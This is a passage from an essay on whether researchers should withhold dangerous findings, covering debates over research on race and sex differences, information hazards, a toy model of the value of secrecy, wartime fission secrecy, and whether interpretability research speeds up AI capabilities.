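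He thinks history supports his claim about how people read the evidence. From nineteenth-century skull measurers to more recent students of heritability, scientists have repeatedly persuaded many people that some group is naturally inferior. Critics have painstakingly exposed the weaknesses, a period of doubt has followed, and then someone has produced a new version. He is more cautious about the social effects, calling his case for them only prima facie and saying it would take a lot of sociological work to establish. This gap is significant because the loss of 10 in the calculation depends on those effects.

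An obvious objection is that the same reasoning would have stopped Galileo and Darwin. Kitcher replies that both men opposed what almost everyone in their societies believed, so public prejudice counted against their evidence. People who claim to have found natural inequalities today disagree with most academics, but many voters and officials are privately inclined to agree with them, so their evidence is likely to get too much credit.

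Critics could also say that exceptions would weaken a valuable general habit of free inquiry. Kitcher answers that scientists can keep the habit and make exceptions only where the harm is clear. He also argues that Mill's principles support him. Mill valued free discussion because people need it to choose and pursue their own idea of a good life, so a follower of Mill has a reason to oppose research that makes this harder for people who already have the least freedom to do it.

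### What Kitcher's argument permits

Kitcher nevertheless opposes an official ban. If a government prohibited research on race and intelligence, people would say that everyone knew what the research would show. Opponents of the ban could present themselves as heirs of Galileo, and the prejudice might grow more than if the research had gone ahead. He expects withdrawing public money to work no better.

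That leaves researchers with a moral duty to refrain, but he doesn't expect many to act on it. People attracted to this research will tend to believe that earlier scientists did better work than their critics admit, or that new methods have solved the old problems. He says the prejudice that makes the research dangerous will also lead them to reject his argument.

Kitcher's argument depends on the public mistaking indecisive evidence for proof, so it doesn't cover findings that are already well established. When the evidence is strong, a careful reader and a prejudiced one can reach the same conclusion, and Kitcher can't object that the public has misjudged it. One could still argue that certain truths would damage people's sense of their own worth so badly that nobody should look for them. Kitcher recognises that this would be a stronger argument and leaves it for separate treatment. His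 argument also doesn't cover Ines's strings, which are dangerous even if everyone judges her evidence perfectly.

### Restriction or better criticism

Kourany (2016), in *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?*, goes further than Kitcher, arguing for tighter restrictions on research into race- and gender-related cognitive differences. Scientists have claimed for centuries that women are intellectually inferior to men and black people to white people. Others have corrected these claims for just as long, yet scientists still make them, and researchers have documented the harm that publishing them does. Kourany argues that the limits everyone already accepts on freedom of research support the tighter restrictions.

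The persistence of these claims is a serious difficulty for Mill. If open criticism reliably removed errors, these claims should have disappeared long ago. But Kitcher warns that official restrictions can strengthen the prejudice they are meant to weaken, so Kourany's proposal could prevent new studies and still leave more people convinced of the old claims.

Eigi thinks Longino's account offers a way to deal with such research without restricting anyone. Longino holds that a research community produces knowledge only to the extent that it answers its critics. Kitcher complains that much work in sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by evolution, has carried on as though nobody had challenged it. If he is right, other scientists can refuse to treat its conclusions as knowledge and tell governments that it is no basis for policy. They can also start rival lines of research from different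 assumptions and bring in more people from the groups concerned.

This is a better answer to the worry about what scientists accept than to the worry about what the public believes, because a politician can still quote a study that most scientists reject. Better criticism may also take decades, and the people Kitcher wants to protect are suffering now. Eigi replies that researchers can immediately begin work based on openly egalitarian assumptions, as long as they expose that work to the same criticism as everyone else's. Kourany has doubted elsewhere that bringing in more people would change much, since privileged scientists select and train the newcomers. But she grants that newcomers have sometimes displaced biased research.

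Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, as Eigi reports, object that only conscientious researchers would follow a duty to refrain. People who believe that inequality is natural would carry on, so the published studies would tilt towards the conclusion that Kitcher fears. This is another case of selective silence, because the researchers who worry most about harm would leave the field. Kitcher has answered that sometimes nobody would take up the abandoned work, and that when others did, conscientious scientists could criticise their biased studies. The second answer would permit some of the research, because often the best way to criticise a bad study is to do a better one.

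In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks challenges Longino's approach on different grounds. If a scientific community must cultivate dissent, it seems obliged to cultivate racist scientists as well. Longino's defenders usually reply that the community can exclude them for ignoring criticism. Hicks finds this standard hard to apply, because hereditarians, who attribute racial inequalities to innate differences, say the same of their opponents. Hicks also thinks the reply misses the main objection to Nazi scientists, which is to their Nazism rather than their closed-mindedness.

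Hicks proposes that funders, journals and professional societies should ask for stronger reasons before supporting hereditarian research, in proportion to the harm they can foresee, though they need not ban it. This proposal relies on Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others.

Requiring stronger evidence is milder than censorship, but its effect on the published record depends on how funders and journals apply the requirement. If a funder asks for a stronger case before it pays for any study of the subject, there will be fewer studies, but they can still support either conclusion. If a journal demands more evidence for a genetic difference than for the absence of one, the published record will be lopsided, like the ten studies against five. Even if inductive risk justifies the journal's higher standard, readers need to know about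 it, or they will take the shortage of published evidence for a difference as evidence that there is none.

### How well people predict harm

Kitcher, Kourany and Hicks all rely on predictions about how people will react to research. Clark, Graso and colleagues tested how accurate such predictions are in *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* (2023). They gave 983 American adults excerpts about six controversial findings. Five came from real papers. One reported that children with same-sex parents were no worse off than other children, and another that junior women benefited more from male mentors than from female ones. The researchers invented the sixth, which described either liberals or conservatives as politically intolerant.

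The researchers asked a third of the participants which of about ten responses to each finding they would support. For the mentoring paper, these included discouraging young women from approaching female mentors, funding programmes to help, and doing more research. The other two-thirds estimated what percentage of American adults would support each response. The researchers could then compare these estimates with the first group's answers.

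Participants overestimated support for harmful responses for all six findings, by margins psychologists would call medium to very large. They underestimated support for helpful responses and for more research. Participants who overestimated harm tended to be more willing to censor science.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings* describes a second experiment, with 882 people and real money. The researchers promised $100 gift cards to the five most accurate forecasters. They also promised to donate $100 to each cause that a majority of the other group supported, which gave that group a reason to answer honestly. As in the first experiment, people correctly expected more support for helpful responses than for harmful ones, but they were too pessimistic about how much support each would get.

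These results cast some doubt on Kitcher's claims about social effects but don't refute them. He thinks many people hold prejudices that they disown in public, and such people might hide them from a survey too. Someone who wouldn't tell a researcher that they favor cutting help for a disadvantaged group might still vote for a politician who promises to do it. The forecasters were members of the public, so the experiments don't show that journal editors or scientists make the same mistake.

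### Why scientists keep quiet

Clark, Jussim and colleagues define scientific censorship as obstructing ideas for reasons other than low scientific quality. Reviewing the evidence, they argue that scientists themselves often do it, to protect vulnerable groups, their colleagues or their own reputations. In one survey they cite, most of the eminent social psychologists questioned said that if genes were found to contribute heavily to sex differences, it would be bad to report this widely. They had been asked to suppose that the finding was true, so they were objecting to the publicity rather than the evidence.

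Scientists can also censor a result without admitting it, perhaps even to themselves. In a study that Clark, Jussim and colleagues describe, ethics boards were more likely to reject a proposal to test for discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical proposal about women or minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them inconsistently. A researcher who received one of these rejections couldn't have detected the bias, because it showed only when someone compared many decisions.

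The paper argues for more research, and some of its authors work for organisations that campaign for free expression in universities. Its case that censorship is increasing relies partly on one of those organisations' records. But the authors admit that nobody knows whether censorship does more good than harm. Clark said in Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023) that silence might be laudable if scholars could perfectly predict the effects of their findings, but she doubted that they could. She and her co-authors suggest comparing past warnings with what happened. They also accept that it may be reasonable to consider harm before publishing when the danger is extreme, tangible and scientifically demonstrable, as with work that raises the risk of a pandemic or a nuclear war.

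Much withholding happens before a paper is submitted to a journal. For *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) interviewed 41 researchers from prestigious American university departments. Nearly half felt constrained by formal controls such as government regulations, but the researchers said unwritten rules affected them more. Several had chosen to study mice or yeast instead of dogs for fear of animal rights groups. Forty-two per cent described others targeting their work for censure. Some unwritten rules were reasonable, and one respondent remarked that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen".

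Political attacks can have similar effects. *The Chilling Effect* examined scientists whose grants had drawn such criticism. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped entire topics. About a tenth said the controversy had made them more committed to finishing their research and spreading the results.

Kempner and colleagues had planned to measure how often scientists avoid forbidden subjects, but dropped the plan after ten trial interviews because few researchers could easily recall deciding against a line of work. Because these decisions are hard to recall, others can't easily correct for the missing evidence. When a government bans a kind of research, readers know about the gap and voters can object to it, but unwritten rules leave few traces. The 41 interviews can't show how common the problem is, since the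 team chose controversial fields and completed interviews with only 43 per cent of the people they approached. The interviews recorded what scientists feared and avoided, so they also can't show whether publication would have done any harm.

### A few dangerous readers

A small number of people could use a finding to do serious damage, and the experiments on public reactions would almost certainly miss them. Clark, Graso and colleagues point out that findings in behavioural science do harm by changing what people believe, which can lead them to make bad decisions. Measuring what share of the public would react badly makes sense for that kind of harm, but with Ines's strings, one capable thief could matter more than millions of well-meaning readers.

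If one American adult in a million would use a published method to commit a serious crime, that would be roughly 260 people. About 330 participants in the first experiment stated their own views, so the chance that they included even one such person is about 0.03 per cent, and that person might well lie. The survey would therefore almost certainly record no support for the crime, making a forecast of zero seem perfectly accurate and a forecast of 5 per cent seem far too pessimistic. Neither forecast would help anyone decide whether 260 criminals could do enough damage to justify secrecy.

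Averages can also hide rare harms that findings cause by changing what people believe. Hicks cites research on how people have used human genetics to justify white supremacist violence, including a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, New York. A survey of ordinary readers would very probably have missed the gunman. But a killer's citation of a study doesn't show that withholding the study would have saved anyone.

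## How much harm does withholding prevent?

Even if 260 Americans would try to use a published method to commit a serious crime, keeping it secret may prevent fewer than 260 crimes. Some would work out the method themselves, and others would lack the skill to use it. Secrecy can also keep warnings from people who might have stopped some of the crimes. To estimate how much harm withholding prevents, a researcher has to compare the harm that would follow publication with the harm that would happen if the method were withheld.

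### What silence can keep secret

Of the types of information hazard Bostrom describes, withholding works best against data hazards, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, provided the data haven't already spread. He pointed out in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 flu virus were already public.

An idea hazard is harder to contain. One of Bostrom's examples is the idea of using nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, to make a bomb. A government that keeps every blueprint secret still reveals that idea when it explodes a bomb.

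An attention hazard is the danger of pointing out which public facts matter most. Staying silent to avoid this danger also withholds guidance from defenders, who need to know where to concentrate.

A signalling hazard arises from what people learn about the speaker. Bostrom's example is a subject that attracts cranks. Able academics avoid it because working on it would make them look flaky, so it may go unstudied even if it is important. Silence can also reveal information. If a laboratory that used to publish on a subject every month suddenly stops, its rivals may guess that it has found something valuable.

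### What attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether publishing a finding would increase or reduce misuse. They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without the paper, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Attackers might also read it in someone else's paper a few months later, which researchers sometimes cite as a reason to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that possibility and ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. Otherwise, ten laboratories with the same dangerous result could each publish it on the grounds that the other nine would.

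That is good advice for a field that can agree on a policy, but a researcher with no influence over the other nine laboratories may follow it and withhold a finding without preventing any harm.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. They must notice the paper and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or know-how that it doesn't supply. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". An original insight is most useful to experts who narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled attackers, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own. A team that publishes its insight but withholds its code therefore mainly hinders less skilled attackers. Research meant for defenders can also help attackers, since a description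 of a detector may show them how to evade it.

Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, and that OpenAI's partial secrecy was therefore futile. They showed that secrecy couldn't stop everyone. But Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should consider all the likely wrongdoers, many of whom have less talent and computing power than a state's propaganda agency. They add that many people may be able to rebuild a model from a paper even if very few could have come up with its ideas.

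Defenders may also already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. A warning adds little to what they know if a technology has only one obvious misuse, but a lot if its weaknesses are numerous and hidden. The benefit then depends on how many more people would look for a fix, whether one exists, and how easily it can spread.

Software flaws are a favourable case for publication. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws without help, so withholding them prevents less harm.

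Locks are a much worse case because their flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published how to work out the master key for a whole building from one ordinary key. He said there was no simple or completely effective remedy except to stop using master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where researchers routinely publish flaws.

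Defenders sometimes gain almost nothing from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had published their work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities, but centrifuge designs would not have helped either country build better bunkers.

### Why software is a poor guide to AI

Many of OpenAI's critics in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security, where defenders benefit from studying attackers' tools. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the same reasoning applies to AI, because people who misuse AI often exploit social habits instead of code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up and which engineers cannot patch. Some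 researchers suggested warning the public about machine-written text, but people who become suspicious of everything they read may also stop believing true reports.

Publishing a model can help others build programs that detect its output. But when researchers used a detector to screen fake news articles generated by their model Grover, the articles that got through were harder to detect unless the researchers retrained the detector on many of them. Even a good detector of fake voices might be impractical if using it meant monitoring phone calls, paying for computing and dealing with false alarms. Some of the main defenders may also learn little from publication, since companies such as Facebook employ AI researchers who could find the same insight themselves.

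Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples and did not count cases, so they can't say how large the fraction is. Their argument also fits some AI findings less well than others. If Ines's strings have a fix, for example, it can spread as easily as a software patch, because a developer can change a chatbot for all its users at once.

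### A model of what secrecy is worth

A simple formula combines these factors. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. The value of withholding a finding is

T(h − d) − c

where T is the number of months until others find the result, h is the harm avoided each month, d is the benefit that defenders lose each month, and c is the fixed cost of secrecy.

Suppose h is 10, d is 4 and c is 20. Each month of secrecy then brings a net gain of 6, so it takes 20/6, or about 3.3 months, to offset the fixed loss of 20. Secrecy results in a net loss of 8 if others find the result after two months, and a net gain of 52 if they take a year.

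The time attackers would need to find the result determines T, their ability to use it affects h, and the prospects for a fix affect d. If a fix is ready and defenders only need to hear about it, d may be larger than h, and secrecy then does more damage the longer it lasts. The fixed cost includes the effort of guarding the secret, and could include what Bostrom calls a norm hazard, the risk that allowing convenient exceptions to truthful reporting will weaken the habit in general.

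The formula leaves out the loss to other researchers who can't build on the result. If that loss is 3 a month, the net benefit of secrecy is only 3 a month, and secrecy takes 6.7 months to do more good than harm. Private warnings shorten the time needed. If Ines tells the developers about her strings and this reduces d from 4 to 1, secrecy does more good than harm after 20/9, or about 2.2 months.

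A more serious problem is that the formula counts delayed harm as prevented harm. If thieves could use a method forever once they had it, a year of silence would prevent a year of thefts. But if banks always learned to stop a new method six months after thieves began using it, silence would only postpone the same six months of thefts. The delay would then be worth little unless someone used it to prepare a defence, as the developers can during Ines's ninety days.

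Nobody knows T in advance. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that others will find the result in one month and a 25 per cent chance that they will take 12. Secrecy is worth −14 in the first case and 52 in the second, so its average value is

0.75 × (−14) + 0.25 × 52 = 2.5

A researcher could reasonably choose secrecy here even though it will probably be a waste. If she considered only the most likely value of T, she would publish.

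Leaks also reduce the value of secrecy, by an amount that depends on who receives them. Suppose others would need 12 months to find the result, but the secret has a 10 per cent chance of leaking at the end of each month. It will then last about 7.2 months on average. If a leak reaches everyone, the value of secrecy falls from 52 to 7.2 × 6 − 20, or about 23. If it reaches only attackers, defenders stay ignorant for the whole year, and the value falls to 7.2 × 10 − 12 × 4 − 20, or about 4. Once attackers have the secret, each further month of silence prevents no harm and leaves defenders worse off by 4, so anyone who learns of such a leak has a strong reason to publish.

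AI research tools could shorten T. If they cut it from 12 months to three, the value of secrecy would fall from 52 to −2. The proofs OpenAI's unreleased model helped generate suggest that such tools can speed up discovery, at least in mathematics. Biologists would probably gain less, because they still have to wait for experiments. A company that makes a discovery with an unreleased model may also keep its lead for longer than its own speed would suggest, because outsiders can't use the model.

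The same tools could also raise h by helping less skilled attackers apply what they read. If h doubled to 20 while T fell to three months, secrecy would be worth 3 × 16 − 20, or 28. So faster rediscovery doesn't by itself make secrecy pointless.

### The failed appeal of 1939

Nuclear physicists had to make these estimates just before the Second World War. The historian Spencer Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed their decisions from letters, cables and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been thinking since 1933 about chain reactions, in which a particle that strikes one nucleus releases more particles to strike others. In January 1939, he learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough neutrons, someone might be able to make a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University,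 to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris he believed to be working on fission. Szilard warned him about bombs and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons. By the middle of that month, the physicists at Columbia had independently found the same thing, so Joliot would have gained almost no time if he alone had kept quiet.

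But nobody had yet published the number of neutrons that each fission releases, which would help determine whether a chain reaction was possible. The Columbia group estimated about two. Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask for a delay in printing the group's papers, and at the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who came first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. In the model's terms, the plan lowered c by protecting the authors' credit, and lowered d by keeping friendly physicists informed. Two prominent British physicists supported it, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate.

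Joliot refused on 7 April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team also thought that a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, and that copies passed around four countries would reach Germany anyway. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The French found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. An American press report had also misled them by wrongly implying that the Washington group had already announced the important result. That group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect.

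Joliot's reasoning was largely an estimate that T was low, and acting on it helped make it true. After he refused to withhold his results, the Columbia physicists gave up on secrecy and published too. It would have been better to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, what the whole field should do, because most of the field was ready to stay silent. Even so, one group could end the secrecy for everyone, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

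The French paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, though the true figure is about 2.5. Weart says the paper prompted official research into nuclear energy in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Katja Grace went further in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

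Neither claim shows how much time silence would have gained. German chemists had helped discover fission, and German physicists could read in March that it released neutrons, so they had good reason to count the neutrons. But Weart says that few laboratories could do the experiment and that only Paris and Columbia were doing it at the time. A pact might have delayed the Germans by months, but probably not years.

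### What the silence of 1940 achieved

Szilard had more success the following year. A nuclear reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, looked suitable. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, made the same request.

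In January 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to serve as a moderator. According to the usual account, given in *Piles of piles* (2020), the Germans then gave up on graphite and depended on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

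Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Fermi's absorption figure for carbon was 3.0 millibarns, a unit for how readily a nucleus captures a passing neutron. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same figure in a report for the German army. The modern figure is about 3.2, but Fermi probably came so close by luck, since the Americans got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942.

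Bothe's figure was 7.5, partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. The Germans therefore learned what was wrong with the test without Fermi's help, but they still had no suitable graphite. In February 1942 the army's reviewers acknowledged the boron and judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Germany was short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and no longer received petroleum coke from America. The Americans, meanwhile, found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite production top wartime priority. After correcting for a mistake that physicists on both sides had made, Park and colleagues estimate that the German graphite absorbed 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the purest American graphite.

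If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's figure was of little use to the Germans because they couldn't make suitable graphite. In that case, h in the model was close to zero, and secrecy had little value however long T was. But Park and colleagues show only that the Germans would have struggled to build a graphite reactor, not what they would have done after reading Fermi's paper. Fermi's measurement might have persuaded them where Heisenberg's prediction had not, and they might have looked for boron sooner. They might also have wasted years on a reactor they couldn't build.

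Secrecy may also have misled an ally, Britain. French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 preferred heavy water, and Weart says the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice. He suggests Fermi's figure could have changed their minds too.

The stronger case for silence concerns plutonium. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper in which he predicted that ordinary uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could undergo fission. Without realising it, he had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Although many people in the field were trying to keep quiet, a vital clue stayed secret for only a few weeks.

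Other physicists protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to screen fission papers before journals printed them. Within weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help. Breit offered authors later publication with the original date, and circulated sensitive papers among a limited number of researchers. Weart concluded that late self-censorship may be "far better than never".

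However, the silence in American journals revealed to at least one Soviet physicist that a secret project existed, though it protected the details. The New York Review of Books, drawing on David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, recounts that Georgy Flerov noticed the journals had stopped printing new work in nuclear physics and correctly inferred why. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* adds that it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, so we can't say that the silence backfired.

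According to MIRI, Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Both can be true because Szilard couldn't know in 1940 that Germany would lack good graphite, so secrecy may have been a sensible bet even if it achieved nothing. This one case also can't establish how often such bets succeed. In a study of the bomb's development, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) warns that the process depended partly on chance and might not turn out the same way twice.

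The bomb itself made the remaining secrets easier to work out. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania began studying an official report on the bomb project and tried to extend it with their own knowledge. According to Physics Today (2012), their work reached dangerous subjects, and they had compiled a book by early 1946. They knew that a bomb was possible and started from the government's own account, so their speed doesn't show how quickly they could have done the same work in 1940.

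Some papers that physicists withheld during the war were still waiting for clearance after it ended. APS News (2024) describes an exchange about the papers on plutonium between John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, and the physicist Edward Condon. Condon agreed that further delay served no useful purpose and would do "actual harm" by interfering with research. He still advised Tate to check with another official before printing them, because of what he called "spy scare hysteria".

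## Findings about how AI models work inside

The physicists who withheld their papers in 1940 feared that someone would build a bomb. Interpretability researchers seldom fear anything so specific. Many hope to make AI models safer, and criminals have little use for a description of how a model stores a fact. The worry is that AI companies, without meaning harm, will use such findings to build stronger models before anyone has learned to control them.

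Understanding a model can help people improve it. An engineer who knows which internal mechanism gives a model some ability can design a new model around that mechanism. She can also use interpretability tools to check partway through training whether the model has learned what she wanted, which saves time on failed attempts. Far more people work on making models stronger than on making them safe, and making them stronger is probably easier. People who favour restricting such findings therefore expect those working on stronger models to use a new insight first.

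Publishing an insight into how AI models work can be worthwhile even if it helps companies build a dangerous model sooner, provided it saves safety researchers enough time. Suppose companies will build a dangerously powerful model in ten years, and safety researchers will learn to control one in eleven. If the insight saves the companies six months and the researchers two years, the model arrives after 9.5 years and the means of control six months earlier. If it instead saves the companies two years and the researchers six months, publication does harm, because the model arrives after eight years and the means of control after 10.5.

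Safety researchers could still gain more from a finding than builders do, despite the builders' advantage. If builders already know a hundred ways to improve a model, one more may save them very little, while safety researchers who have hardly any good ideas could gain a lot from one.

### Rules for publishing

In April 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, proposed judging each piece of interpretability work by how much it would help safety compared with how much it would make models more capable. They suggested publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work at first only to a few trusted people and organisations. Researchers could post work of intermediate risk on a forum that safety researchers read, or release it as a preprint without promoting it at a conference. They thought most of the direct benefit to safety comes from a fairly small community,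 so sharing work with a limited audience might preserve much of that benefit.

They considered foundational insights the most dangerous, because these could change how engineers design or train models. Methods that only detect something inside a model seemed less risky, and further evidence for a known result seemed safer still. They told beginners working without a mentor not to worry much, but advised everyone else to be cautious by default, since nobody can unpublish a paper. They also warned that five harmless minor papers don't show that a major one will be harmless, because a few findings have most of the effect.

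These criteria work best in easy cases. The uses of a foundational insight may take years to appear, so a researcher may have to decide whether to publish it before she knows what they are. Safety may also be hard to separate from capability. One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought that safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who understood that much could probably also build much better models.

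In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly strengthen AI, and that secrecy would hinder the field's growth. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to matter for safety, it would produce serious capability gains first, so researchers would have to start working in private before those gains arrived. He wanted people from different organisations to form a network, share their findings freely within it, and promise not to use them to build more capable systems.

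Soares admitted that closed research would be slower, and thought it much more important to stop the open publication of work aimed directly at stronger models. He left the decision to the researchers, and mainly wanted them to acknowledge that they faced a trade-off.

His network resembles the manuscript exchange Weisskopf proposed in 1939, and a single member could likewise end the secrecy for everyone. Its members would also share a view of AI's dangers, so they would be poor critics of one another's assumptions. A reader who replied to *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* objected that if only cautious researchers hold back, people who think safety will take care of itself will build the fastest-improving systems.

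### What the builders of H3 took from interpretability

When Soares wrote, engineers had already built something from an interpretability finding. Anthropic researchers led by Catherine Olsson had described mechanisms called induction heads in Transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. When a word reappears, an induction head finds its first appearance and copies whatever came next. If a story has mentioned Ada Quill, the mechanism makes the model likely to write "Quill" the next time it reaches "Ada". Olsson's team argued that such mechanisms account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from the text it is given.

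Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to improve a rival design, the state space model. A Transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, a process called attention, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the current input, xᵢ is the summary so far, and yᵢ is the output. Training sets the values of A, B, C and D. For a text of length N, the computation needed for training grows roughly as N log N instead of N², which is much less for long texts. But these models had been worse than Transformers at predicting language.

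To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two puzzles closely related to the ones Olsson's team had studied. In the first, a model read 30 symbols and had to recall the one that had followed a special marker. A model using attention got every answer right. Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, got 35.6 and 6.8 per cent right, where guessing would get 5 per cent. In the second puzzle, called associative recall, a model read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and had to answer "2". The attention model again got every answer right, while S4D and Gated State Spaces got 86 and 78 per cent.

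Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs were bad at remembering what had followed a particular symbol and at comparing symbols far apart. They built a new layer, H3, to do both. In simplified form, its output is

Q × Long(Short(K) × V)

where Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, and Short and Long are state space models that serve as short-term and long-term memories. In the second puzzle, the part of the layer that handles "a" works as follows. When "2" arrives, the short-term memory still holds the "a" before it, so the inner multiplication lets "2" into the long-term memory. When "4" arrives, the symbol before it was "c", and the multiplication keeps it out. The outer multiplication releases the stored "2" only when "a" appears again. H3 got 100 per cent on the first puzzle and 99.8 per cent on the second.

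H3 also did better than S4D and Gated State Spaces on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), S4D scored 24.9, Gated State Spaces 24.0, H3 21.0 and a Transformer 20.6. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest beat the Transformer with a score of 19.6.

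This gain was measured and has a documented link to an interpretability finding, but the finding doesn't account for all of it. Gated State Spaces, which had done barely better than guessing on the induction puzzle, scored 19.8 once it too had two attention layers, and H3's lead over it shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. Most of the hybrid's advantage over the Transformer therefore came from mixing the two kinds of layer, which didn't require H3. Other researchers had also used associative recall as a test in 2016, so someone might have noticed the weakness without reading about induction heads.

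Fu and colleagues' largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, against 5.7 for a Transformer of the same size. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as its Transformer counterpart. The strongest models of the time were far larger. H3 helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan to write their proposal, but Chan later argued that H3 should not change anyone's mind much. As far as he knew, no capability gain credited to interpretability had contributed to the strongest models or lasted as models grew. He saw this as an example of computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that rely on human insight.

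### What happened to the idea at larger scale

The evidence has become more mixed since Chan made that argument. In *Mamba* (2023), Tri Dao, who had helped to build H3, and Albert Gu tested a new design on the induction puzzle. They trained it on sequences of 256 symbols and reported that it solved the puzzle perfectly on sequences of up to about a million. The design's main novelty was an inner layer that can select which information to keep. On a related copying task, H3 got 57 per cent right with its usual inner layer and 99.7 per cent with the new one.

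Large models now use Mamba's descendants. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mainly from Mamba-2 layers and layers that activate only part of the network at a time, with a few attention layers. NVIDIA claims that these models can match the best accuracy on leading reasoning tests and run faster than Transformers of similar size. The version in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest H3 model. NVIDIA kept the hybrid design for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Researchers who design new state space models still use the induction puzzle and credit it to Fu and colleagues, as in *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026).

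Some of H3's line of work has lasted as models grew, but saying that a paper on induction heads produced Nemotron would overstate its role. State space models are older than that paper, and NVIDIA uses Mamba-2 layers because they need only a fixed amount of memory while generating text. Measuring the paper's contribution would require knowing what Gu and Dao would have built without it. Its influence is even harder to measure at companies that keep their training methods secret, because outsiders can't check whether those companies borrowed the idea.

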